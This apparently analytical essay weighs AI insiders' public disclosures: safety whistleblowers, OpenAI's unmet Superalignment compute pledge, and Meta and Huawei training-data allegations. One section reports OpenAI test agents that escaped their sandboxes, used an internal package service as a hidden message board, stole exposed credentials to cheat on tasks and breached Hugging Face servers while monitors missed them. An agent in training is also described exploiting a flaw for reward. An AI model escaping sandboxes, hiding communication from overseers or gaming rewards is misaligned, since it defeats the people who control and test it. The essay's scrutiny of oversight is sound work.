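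Companies made the least progress on the fourth principle. In 2025 the terms at OpenAI and Google DeepMind still restricted some public disclosures. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. The researchers said their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns.

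### Senate testimony in September 2024

On 17 September 2024, Saunders testified to a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. An investigator could check this factual claim against the company's old access settings and security reports, but it concerns how OpenAI protected its models after training them. Saunders also said he had lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about more advanced AI, which is a judgement.

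Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, testified at the same hearing that leading companies were entirely serious about building human-level AI, and that the public underestimated this. Her main point was about the companies' goals, which a board member is well placed to know. She is less likely to have known details of training such as the inputs to a reward function.

### The resignations of February 2026

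On 9 February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving. He wanted, in part, to write poetry, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). His warning of a "world in peril" drew attention, and Good Morning America used the phrase in its headline, *Expert at AI company resigns with warning of 'world in peril'* (2026).

Quitting a leading AI company suggests that a warning is sincere, but this warning was a judgement about the state of the world and contained no checkable claim about training.

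Others left at about the same time. Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, described several researchers responsible for safeguards publicly quitting OpenAI and Anthropic within a week. These departures don't necessarily corroborate one another, since the researchers may have had different complaints.

### Jacob Coxon and the "Anthropic whistleblower"

In its October story about the OpenAI dismissals, CBS News linked to a video about an "Anthropic whistleblower" repeating a warning in testimony. The whistleblower was almost certainly Jacob Coxon, who had testified to the New York City Council four days earlier. Two other former insiders testified that day, but neither was from Anthropic.

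Coxon had spent three years on pre-training research at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). That gave him direct knowledge of the first large training run, but not necessarily of the rewards and oversight methods used later in training. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, saying that AI companies "are gambling with our lives". He also said that executives privately feared catastrophe while racing to build the technology, as Hajdari (2026) reported in *A gamble with our lives*.

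The claim about executives' private fears is partly factual, though hard to check without witnesses to the conversations. Some of Coxon's colleagues made similar statements about themselves. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. Common Dreams quotes Hubinger as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and Samuel Marks, another Anthropic employee, as saying that developers carried on because of commercial incentives and a belief that less responsible rivals would otherwise get there first.

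People who still worked at the company made these admissions, which are not what an employee would say to please an employer. The admissions make it more likely that Coxon described the mood accurately, but they concern beliefs about the future. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan comes closest to a fact about Anthropic's work, though people could disagree about what counts as a plan.

Joe Benton had managed Anthropic's Scalable Oversight team, so he was in a better position than Coxon to know how the company supervised its models. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that competition pushed every frontier company to invest too little in safety. He thought luck was part of the reason Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as OpenAI's, in which its agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

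Benton had left Anthropic about two weeks before he wrote this, and before Coxon's post, so his departure is separate evidence about discontent there. Coxon's resignation did prompt him to explain himself more fully. Without numbers, such as the share of staff or computing power that went to safety, underinvestment remains a judgement. Benton gave a reason to think that companies skimp on oversight, but he did not identify an oversight method that Anthropic had failed to apply.

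Within days of the public warnings, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI said they agreed that AI development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Coxon prompted this response without revealing any new fact about how either of his former employers trained its models.

### The New York City Council hearing

On 5 October 2026 Coxon testified voluntarily to the council that humanity was "more likely than not" to lose control of AI on the current path, and that this could end in extinction. Stan (2026), in *'More likely than not that humanity loses control'*, reports that Coxon also said AI now wrote most of the code at these companies and staff no longer checked it very carefully.

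An investigator could test that claim by comparing how much code the companies accepted with how long people spent reviewing it. Careless review could seriously affect training if the code includes reward functions, because it might allow mistakes like the one that exposed some Anthropic models' chains of thought to the reward function. But Coxon was speaking about several companies, only two of which he had worked for, and "very carefully" is imprecise. The claim would have been much easier to check if he had given a date, a team and an example of unreviewed training code.

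Kokotajlo, testifying under subpoena, said that the companies were poor at detecting misaligned AI (systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend) and were getting worse. He said safety fixes might prove to be "duct tape that will fall off later". He cited the checkable fact that OpenAI had taken days to discover what its agents had done in the Hugging Face hack. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in 2024, two years before the hack, so he could not have seen the delay from inside. OpenAI's records or an independent investigation would be better evidence of the delay than his testimony as a former insider.

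Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, also testified under subpoena. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three. He said he had tried to stop a deal between Google and the Pentagon by sending Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures, and that Google signed while senior policy staff were still reviewing the proposals. Emails and the date on the contract could confirm or refute most of his account of the deal. The account is precise, but it describes a company's decision about selling AI rather than training it.

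The insiders who spoke publicly gave many estimates of risk, some checkable facts about security and management, and very little about training runs. Confidentiality explains this better than fear of sounding alarmist, since even serving staff bluntly predicted disaster. Achiam said in 2024 that staff had always been free to discuss the danger of advanced AI in public, provided they did not share confidential information.

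The New York City Council tried to encourage more specific disclosures. Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, quotes the council's speaker, Julie Menin, inviting current and former employees to come forward "either on the record or confidentially". The council was also considering a proposal to give whistleblowers part of the fines paid by AI companies that break the law. Such a reward might persuade someone to report an illegal act, though an engineer who reported a dangerous but legal training decision would get nothing.

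## Two reports that safety work at OpenAI fell short: computing power in 2024 and test monitoring in 2026

Two news reports about OpenAI made more specific allegations than most of the public warnings. In May 2024, about six unnamed people told Fortune that OpenAI had not given a safety team the computing power it had promised. In September 2026, The New York Times reported, after reading internal emails, that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of new models during tests. Fortune relied on its sources' memories, while the Times relied largely on documents that staff had written before anything went wrong.

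### The promise of 20%

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, led by Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike. The team was to develop ways to supervise AI systems much more capable than people. Existing training methods rely on people to judge a model's work, and OpenAI expected these methods to stop working once models far surpassed people.

OpenAI promised in *Introducing Superalignment* that, over the next four years, it would devote 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to superintelligence alignment, the task of making such systems follow human intent. Leike said at the time that 20% "is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

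Sutskever and Leike left in mid-May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. On 17 May Leike wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months. He said they were sometimes "struggling for compute" and that the research was getting harder to do. Vox first reported OpenAI's exit agreements that same day, when departing employees could still lose their equity for criticising the company. As co-leader, Leike knew first-hand what his team had asked for and received, but he gave no figures.

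Four days later, Kahn (2024) published a fuller account in Fortune, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. OpenAI divided up its computing power every quarter, and researchers who needed more between budgets could ask for "flex" compute. Kahn's sources said that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the Superalignment team's flex requests, although the team's total budget never came close to the promised 20%. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. The team still published research, including an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

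OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Fortune's requests for comment. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had already replied to Leike on X. They thanked him, wrote that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model", and said the company would put more weight on testing models in development. In Kahn's account of the reply, they neither disputed the shortage nor mentioned the 20%.

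### How much OpenAI owed, and to whom

The words "to date" limit the total to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Later purchases don't count, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power as the company grew. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" and wrote of the computing power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could be read as including future purchases.

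It is less clear how OpenAI meant to spread the 20% over the four years. One of Kahn's sources said the team never received a clear way to calculate it, and suggested three possibilities. To compare them, suppose the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 would do 100 units of work in a year.

| Possible meaning | Owed over four years | Owed by May 2024, after ten months |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 80 units | about 17 units |
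| 5% every year | 20 units | about 4 units |
| 1% or 2% a year for three years, then the rest | 20 units | about 1 or 2 units |

If the team had received 2 units by May 2024, it would have had about an eighth of what it was owed under the first interpretation, half under the second and all under the third. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could argue that most of the computing power was still to come.

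That argument would be weak. The plainest reading of the pledge is that OpenAI would devote a fifth of its July 2023 computing power to the problem throughout the four years, and if Kahn's sources are right, it did not do so while the team existed. It is also hard to see why a company planning to provide most of the computing power in the fourth year would disband the main team in the first.

OpenAI has a better defence in the next line of its announcement, which called the Superalignment team the company's "chief basic research bet" but expected "many teams to contribute". Work on the same problem by other teams could therefore count towards the 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that some researchers continued similar work elsewhere in the company after the team closed. Kahn's sources could thus be right that the team never got 20%, while OpenAI could still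 claim to be keeping its promise.

According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team got only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware. The size of the shortfall depends on the total used for comparison. If OpenAI's computing power had doubled since July 2023, 2% of the new total would equal 4% of the old one, not far below the 5% a year in the table. But old chips do less work than new ones, so counting chips would overstate the computing power the team received.

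### The records that could settle it

OpenAI's quarterly compute budgets and usage logs for July 2023 to May 2024 could settle most of the factual dispute. An investigator would want each team's hours on each type of chip and a list of the compute OpenAI had secured when it made the promise. To test the defence about other teams, the investigator would also need to know which of those teams' projects OpenAI counted as superintelligence alignment.

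Refusals of flex requests don't by themselves show that OpenAI neglected safety, because research teams commonly want more chips than they get. Judging the refusals requires knowing how often other teams were refused. If OpenAI refused 80% of the Superalignment team's requests and 75% of everyone else's, the complaint would be mostly about a general shortage. If it refused only 20% of other teams' requests, the complaint would be much more serious.

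None of these records would show what OpenAI originally meant by its promise. That would take a memo or messages from the people who drafted it, if they ever agreed on a method.

Without the records, readers have to judge the sources. The six may have learned of the refusals from McGrew or from one another, so they are not necessarily independent witnesses. Five said the problems got worse after November 2023, when the board briefly removed Altman with Sutskever's support, while another said the team had struggled from the start. This disagreement makes it less likely that the sources had coordinated their stories, but a dated log would be more reliable than memory for establishing the timing.

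The team very likely received much less than 20%. Leike said under his own name that it was short of compute, the sources agreed on the main point, and nobody at OpenAI publicly offered a different figure. It is less certain whether OpenAI broke its promise.

Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs, their vested equity or both. Their anonymity weakened the disclosure as evidence, since readers could not check which team each source had worked on or what they had seen.

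### The Hugging Face breach

The second report concerns the months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident, published in August, that it was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. They were not supposed to have open internet access, but they could fetch software packages through an internal service called Artifactory.

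The agents used Artifactory as a message board, and from 8 July they exploited a flaw in it to reach the internet. Many were trying to cheat on their tasks. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold solutions, found login credentials that its users had accidentally exposed online, and used them to get in. By 13 July they had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

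### The emails and OpenAI's own account

Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) carries the New York Times report of 29 September. Months before the breach, two employees emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. They worried that this left the company unable to tell how advanced the models were or to keep them secure. Executives told them the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could be released on time.

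The employees also said that OpenAI added no security measures in response. This claim relies on their word, since an email requesting a change can't show that nobody later made it. An investigator could check the claim by comparing the monitoring settings from before and after the exchange.

A Chinese account of the same report, 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), adds that staff had raised concerns about testing for months. The two employees said the company ignored the concerns or acted too slowly each time. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company took every safety report seriously and had internal channels for them. He acknowledged that it needed to improve its practices faster and said it had slowed some development. In 凤凰网's account, he did not deny that the exchange took place.

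OpenAI had conceded much of the employees' point a month earlier. Its technical report said that it had mainly used chain-of-thought monitoring on models doing internal coding, and less on research work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published on the same day, states more directly that the monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". The company had little reason to invent this, and it supports the employees' general complaint, although their emails may have been about earlier tests.

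The technical report also describes several missed warnings. Sabin (2026) summarised them for Axios in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in a test, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken control of Artifactory. The leaders handling that incident did not understand why the message board mattered, and cybersecurity tests resumed two days later.

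These signals all came from OpenAI's systems or from people watching them, and the account of missed warnings does not include the employees' emails. Mowshowitz complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that the technical report contained essentially no reasoning by OpenAI employees. Twenty House Democrats later objected that OpenAI had also left the warnings out of its 31 August reply to Congress, according to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was unlikely to fill the gap, because OpenAI had asked for a review of only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

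### What the emails prove

The emails are excellent evidence that executives knew of the concern. Reporters read them, and OpenAI did not call them fake. They were also sent months before the breach, so they record what the senders thought at the time. A colleague's memory of their own worries may be less reliable, because people easily come to believe after a disaster that they saw it coming.

Documents can still mislead, because sources choose which emails to show reporters and a later message might change how the earlier ones should be read. It also matters how many other warnings executives received. If staff send hundreds a year and most come to nothing, some will seem to have predicted any accident that happens. Executives would still have had to consider this warning, but ignoring it would be less damning than ignoring the only one they received.

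The emails provide almost no evidence about whether the monitoring the employees wanted would have stopped the breach, because the employees could have written the same emails either way.

OpenAI's own analysis gives some reason to think monitoring would have helped. The company says the system it was using by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Constantin reports that in a replay OpenAI described in October, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. But by then OpenAI had used its investigation to make its monitoring better at catching this type of behaviour, so a monitor installed in the spring might have missed it.

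Staff would also have had to act on the alert. On 27 June they received one, traced it to the right test and let the test continue. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a monitor had an 80% chance of flagging the agents and staff had a 50% chance of stopping the test in response, the chance of preventing the breach would have been 40%, so the staff's response matters as much as the monitor's detection. OpenAI has since changed its rules and now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

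### When recollection is more specific

AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story from November, relies on five unnamed people who said that staff had complained to OpenAI's leaders and board about weak security since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Some staff concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. Executives could disagree with that impression, and it is harder to test than a recollection that includes technical details.

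The five also said that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to the code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it kept much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one did not contain all its code or any model weights. Someone with the old access settings could check who was right about a particular project. By contrast, the Superalignment team's sources made a claim about a percentage without an agreed total, and OpenAI never publicly gave its own figure.

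The dispute also matters for judging how much insiders can know about training. If many employees could read code for projects other than their own, more of them could have checked a claim about a reward function than OpenAI's "information tenting" would suggest. But the most important training code may have been in files they could not see, if OpenAI is right about the separate repositories.

### From testing to training

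The employees' emails were about tests of new models, so they don't show how OpenAI rewarded those models in training or whether anyone monitored the training runs. OpenAI says in its summary that monitors covered many of its main reinforcement learning runs before the incident, which suggests that monitoring was better in training than in testing.

But training and testing shared some weaknesses. OpenAI ran them in the same system of sandboxes, and agents left the first note on the message board during a training run on 12 May. Pressure to release models on time could also affect decisions about training, though the emails are only indirect evidence of that.

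The best evidence about training came from OpenAI's own review. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed the systems around them during a training run that helped produce the model mainly responsible for the breach. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw that let it reach the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI long before this run, told the Times that the company's training practices were sloppy and had encouraged such tendencies.

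OpenAI found the trend by searching old training records after the breach. It did not say in its summary whether monitors had covered that run and missed the behaviour, or had not covered it. An employee who worked on the run might know, and could point an investigator to the monitoring settings and any alerts from May and June.

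## Allegations about training data at OpenAI, Meta and Huawei

Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher, said in October 2024 that the company had broken copyright law by training on other people's work. In April 2025 someone claiming to work at Meta wrote anonymously that the company's leaders had suggested adding test questions to Llama 4's training data. In July 2025 another anonymous person, claiming to work at Huawei, wrote that the company had built several of its Pangu models from competitors' models.

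OpenAI disputed Balaji's view of the law but not the facts he described. The anonymous authors were harder to assess, but the Pangu author gave outsiders much more to check than the Llama 4 author did.

### Suchir Balaji and OpenAI's web data

Balaji left OpenAI in August 2024 after nearly four years. He had helped gather and organise the internet data behind ChatGPT, according to eDiscovery Today's *Former OpenAI Researcher Says the Company Broke Copyright Law* (2024), which summarised his interview with The New York Times. In *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, Meyer (2024) quotes Balaji as saying that staff had thought of their work as research, and that with a research project "you can, generally speaking, train on any data".

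This is good evidence of what OpenAI did. Balaji was describing his own job under his own name, and former colleagues could have contradicted him. OpenAI replied that it trained on "publicly available data" in a way protected by fair use, the part of US law that permits some copying without permission. Publicly available articles are usually still under copyright, so OpenAI was defending the copying, not denying it. The company had already told a UK House of Lords committee that it would be impossible to train leading models without copyrighted material, so an insider wasn't needed to establish that OpenAI used it.

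Working on the data gave Balaji no special authority on whether the copying was illegal. US courts weigh four factors when deciding whether a use is fair: its purpose, the nature of the original work, how much of the work was taken, and the effect on the work's market. In his essay *When does generative AI qualify for fair use?* (2024), Balaji wrote that he thought none of them favoured ChatGPT. As evidence of the effect on the market, he cited a study that found that traffic to Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, fell by about 12% after ChatGPT's release. He also argued that unlicensed training costs copyright owners money, since developers were already paying some of them for licences.

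His most original argument was about how much information from the training data ends up in a model's answers. It relies on entropy, a measure of how unpredictable text is. If a model's output is much more predictable than ordinary text, Balaji reasoned, the difference reflects information from the training data. Under his assumptions:

share of output drawn from training data ≥ 1 − (entropy of the output ÷ entropy of ordinary text)

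In one example, Balaji assumed that English has about 0.95 bits of entropy per character. An answer with 0.19 bits per character would then draw at least 80% of its content from the training data (1 − 0.19 ÷ 0.95). He estimated this share at between 73% and 94% for a few ChatGPT answers. He called the analysis rough and said post-training might make these figures too high. An answer can also be predictable simply because the question has only one correct answer.

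A well-informed outsider could have written Balaji's essay. He wrote that ChatGPT's training data "is not publicly known", and he avoided saying that it included Stack Overflow. Meyer notes that Balaji was not a lawyer, and that many copyright lawyers thought a fair use defence should succeed.

Early court rulings on generative AI were mixed. In June 2025 one federal judge found that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Another ruled for Meta, but thought that damage to the market for the originals could often defeat a fair use defence. Balaji had made a similar argument, though the judge did not need his testimony to reach that view.

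### What the copyright lawsuits sought from Balaji

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023. On 18 November 2024 its lawyers told the court that Balaji had "unique and relevant documents". He was one of at least 12 people, many of them current or former OpenAI staff, whom the lawyers named as likely to have useful material. According to a court filing made a week later in a copyright case, OpenAI had agreed to search Balaji's files for material on the concerns he had raised.

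Such files could show which sources OpenAI copied, who approved them and whether staff believed the copying was legal. Evidence of what staff believed could increase the damages OpenAI owes, because US law raises the maximum statutory damages from $30,000 to $150,000 per work when infringement is wilful. Balaji's remark about the research mindset is also relevant to wilfulness, although OpenAI could cite it as a sign that staff acted in good faith.

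On 26 November police found Balaji dead in his San Francisco apartment. The city's medical examiner ruled his death a suicide, and police found no evidence of foul play, as Fortune (2024) reported. The lawyers could no longer question him under oath, and a court might exclude his statements to a newspaper as hearsay. They could still seek his documents, and other people who had worked on the data could still testify.

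The Times was suing OpenAI when it published Balaji's account, as eDiscovery Today pointed out, so there is reason to wonder what the newspaper left out. But the lawsuit doesn't much weaken Balaji's description of his own job, which OpenAI did not challenge.

### The anonymous post about Llama 4

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. Within days, a post on 1point3acres, a Chinese-language forum in North America, had spread to Reddit. Its author claimed to be a researcher in Meta's generative AI organisation, but VentureBeat described the post as unverified.

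The author wrote that Llama 4 had done poorly in internal tests, and that company leaders had suggested "blending test sets from various benchmarks" into post-training to get a "presentable" result. Benchmarks are sets of tasks used to compare models, and a model trained on those tasks may score well on them without being any better at other work.

Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* translates more of the post. The post's author mentioned an end-of-April deadline, and claimed to have resigned and to have asked Meta to leave their name off Llama 4's technical report. They had "also heard" that Meta's vice president of AI had resigned for the same reason.

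Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, replied on X that the claim that Meta had trained on test sets was "simply not true and we would never do that". He said people were seeing uneven quality because the services running the models needed several days to get their software working properly.

Al-Dahle denied that Meta had trained on test sets, while the author had written that leaders suggested doing so. Both statements could be true if staff refused or the leaders changed their minds. The author called the practice unacceptable, which implies that somebody carried it out, but did not describe seeing the data or the training run.

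The rumour about the vice president has little support. Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* identifies her as Joelle Pineau, Meta's head of AI research, who had announced her departure the week before. But according to VentureBeat, Pineau worked in a separate research organisation, thanked her managers warmly and promoted the Llama 4 release. This doesn't disprove the rumour, since people sometimes leave politely when they are unhappy. The author was only repeating hearsay, so an error in it would not mean they were wrong about their own team.

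Users' complaints don't help much either. In one independent test, Maverick scored 16% on a benchmark of 225 coding tasks, well below older models of similar size. The low score could mean that Meta inflated its official scores, or that the software running the model had bugs, as Al-Dahle said. The anonymous author mentioned complaints like this in the post, but someone with no connection to Meta could have read them and invented an explanation.

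### The special version on LMArena

The strongest evidence that Meta had presented Llama 4 misleadingly came from LMArena, a site that ranks models by the votes of visitors, who compare answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. Llama 4 Maverick ranked second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to The Verge's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*.

Nathan Lambert, a former Meta researcher, pointed out that the ranked version of Maverick was not the one Meta had released. In its chart, Meta described the ranked version as "optimized for conversationality". Lambert thought that version was juvenile and used a lot of emojis, while the released model was "quite smart" and had a reasonable tone.

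LMArena said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head contests so that people could judge the answers, and added the released version to the ranking, where it came 32nd.

Meta had therefore used one model's score to promote a different model, which the public could download. This doesn't show that Meta trained on test questions, because LMArena has no fixed set of questions. Visitors write their own prompts, and Meta could have reached second place by tuning a model to the style that voters liked.

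Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. LeCun was senior and spoke under his own name, so his account deserves more weight than the anonymous post. But he did not run the team that built Llama 4 and may have learned this second-hand.

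LeCun's remarks and the LMArena ranks support the broader part of the anonymous claim, that Meta wanted the results to look better than its released model deserved. They don't prove the specific allegation about post-training, because Meta could have reported the best-scoring version for each test without training any model on the test questions.

An investigator could settle the question by searching Meta's post-training data for benchmark questions, but outsiders know very little about that data. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* scores Meta zero for identifying the five largest public datasets behind its model. An outsider could instead write new questions of the same type and difficulty as an existing benchmark and see whether Llama 4 does much worse on them. A large gap would suggest that the model had trained on the old questions, though perhaps by accident, since web pages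 often reproduce them. The anonymous author did not name a benchmark in the published extracts, so it isn't clear which one to check.

### The anonymous post about Pangu

On 30 June 2025 Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion parameters and publicly downloadable weights. Huawei said it had trained the model entirely on its own Ascend chips, an important claim for a company with restricted access to Nvidia's chips. On 4 July a group called HonestAGI published an analysis arguing that Huawei had derived the model from Qwen 2.5 14B, a smaller model from its Chinese competitor Alibaba.

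Huawei's research division, Noah's Ark Lab, denied this the next day. The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied* (2025) reported the lab's statement that Pangu Pro MoE was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The lab did say it had used some open-source code, and The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports that it described this code as properly licensed and marked.

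On 6 July someone who claimed to work on the Pangu team published a long account on GitHub, *盘古之殇*, roughly "The Sorrow of Pangu". The author accused Huawei's small-model laboratory of repeatedly taking another company's model, enlarging or altering it, training it further and presenting the result as Huawei's own work. The post named three examples:

- Pangu 135B V2, allegedly built from Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 110B
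- Pangu Pro MoE, allegedly built from Qwen 2.5 14B
- a model with 718 billion parameters, allegedly built from DeepSeek-V3, which another Chinese company had developed

The author also defended some of Huawei's work, writing that their own team had trained Pangu 135B V3, released as Pangu Ultra, from scratch. The author said Huawei had also trained a second model with 718 billion parameters without using anyone else's weights.

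To show that they worked at Huawei, the author named managers, explained how the company organised its teams and recalled working Saturdays in Suzhou, with afternoon tea and, once, crayfish. The author admitted that part of the account was hearsay from colleagues, including the story that staff had deliberately trained on dirty data to hide traces of Qwen.

The author may have wanted to hurt the accused laboratory, which was a rival within the company. The author complained that it took other teams' data and code and got the credit. But the author also admitted having signed some of the technical reports, called this a permanent stain on their record, and was trying to get their name removed. Someone inventing a story to hurt a rival would have had little reason to include this admission.

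The author wrote that the laboratory had used more computing power to disguise the origins of Pangu Pro MoE than it would have needed to train a similar model from scratch. This seems an odd shortcut, but the laboratory may have borrowed a model because doing so produced impressive results quickly. The author recalled that the borrowed model had caught up with an existing Pangu model in internal tests within days of starting training.

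The post also helps explain why such a practice might stay secret even if many people knew. The author wrote that team members wanted to report the first case through Huawei's business-conduct channel, but that managers had reportedly stopped them. One departing colleague refused to write a public farewell about the problem, partly because they feared making things worse for those who stayed. In a later update, the author said Huawei was probably investigating and collecting names.

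Huawei's denial of 5 July came before this post and concerned only Pangu Pro MoE, so it did not address the allegations about the other two models. Wang Yunhe, whom the author accused of leading the effort, resigned from Huawei in March 2026, and DigiTimes reported that this revived scrutiny of the controversy. The resignation does not corroborate the allegations, because people leave companies for many reasons.

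### The comparison of weights

One way to check whether a model was derived from an older one is to compare their weights. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), the HonestAGI paper, measured how widely the weights varied in the parts of each layer that handle attention, the mechanism that relates words to one another. It then compared how this variation changed from layer to layer in different models. Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen 2.5 14B had an average correlation of 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match. Most other pairs of models had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7.

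The main objection is that a high score doesn't prove copying unless one knows how often unrelated models score as high. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, note that most methods of this type produce a similarity score, and that researchers must calibrate a threshold to get a yes-or-no answer from it. HonestAGI's main comparison covered 12 models, which make only 66 pairs. Even if one unrelated pair in 50 scored as high as 0.927, a set of 66 would include no such pair about a quarter of the time, assuming the pairs were independent.

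Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, recall that people argued for days about the figure of 0.927 until they saw it beside the range for unrelated models. Their tool compares several features of the weights and reports only that these are "statistically consistent" with one model having come from another. HonestAGI's result likewise supports the Pangu author's claim but does not prove it.

According to zhangxinyue (2025), HonestAGI also found an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's code. This shows that Huawei reused some of the Qwen team's code. Open-source licences often allow such reuse, and it fits Huawei's explanation. A developer can use another company's code to train a model from scratch, so the notice is weak evidence of where the weights came from.

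HonestAGI published its comparison before the Pangu author's post, so the comparison did not depend on the author's claims. But the author had read HonestAGI's analysis and thought it might not be strong enough. Anyone who had read it could have named Qwen 2.5 14B as the source of Pangu Pro MoE, so the post's other details are a better test of whether the author had inside knowledge.

### What made the anonymous claims testable

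Several details in the Pangu post point to a particular file or record, though most of these are inside Huawei.

| What the author alleged | Who could check | How |
|---|---|---|
| Pangu Pro MoE came from Qwen 2.5 14B | Anyone | Compare the released weights |
| Pangu 135B V2 had 82 layers, while the previous version had 107 | Huawei staff, and any customers who received the model's files | Read the two configuration files |
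| The code for 135B V2 still used the class name "Qwen" | Huawei staff with access to old code | Search the version history |
| The run based on DeepSeek-V3 loaded its weights from a folder called "deepseekv3" | Huawei staff with access to the training jobs | Read the job's settings and logs |
| Managers stopped a report about the first case | The staff and managers involved | Interview them separately and look for messages |

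Names help an investigator find witnesses and check whether the author knows the company. But someone could know details such as the crayfish in Suzhou without knowing where a model came from. Facts about the model itself are more useful. An ordinary employee would be unlikely to guess that a version had exactly 82 layers, and a single configuration file could disprove the claim if it were false.

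Dates would have made both allegations easier to check. The Pangu author placed events in a rough order but seldom gave the day or month of a training run, so an investigator might have to search many logs. The Llama 4 author mentioned the deadline at the end of April. Meta's planning documents could confirm it, but many employees might have known the deadline without knowing anything about the post-training data.

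A disclosure is most useful to outsiders when it predicts something they can check publicly. In the earlier example, an anonymous post raised the probability of a claim from 20% to 43%. Suppose the post also predicts that two models' weights will match. If such a match appears 80% of the time when the claim is true and 2% of the time when it is false, finding one raises the probability to about 97%. If false claims produce a match 20% of the time, the probability rises only to 75%. The missing threshold for the figure of 0.927 therefore matters a great deal.

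A prediction is also more convincing if its author could not already have known the result. The match between Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen 2.5 14B was public two days before the Pangu post. The post's author newly predicted that 135B V2 would resemble Qwen 1.5 110B, that one of the two 718-billion-parameter models would resemble DeepSeek-V3, and that 135B V3 would show no such resemblance to another developer's model. If all three predictions were confirmed, they would be much harder to dismiss as lucky guesses, because the author had said which models would match and which would not. Testing them would require the weights of the right versions.

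Precise details also make an anonymous author easier to identify. Many people at Huawei could have described the Saturday teas, but far fewer would have seen which folder a training job loaded. The author withheld internal records because they feared that the company's information security staff would trace them.

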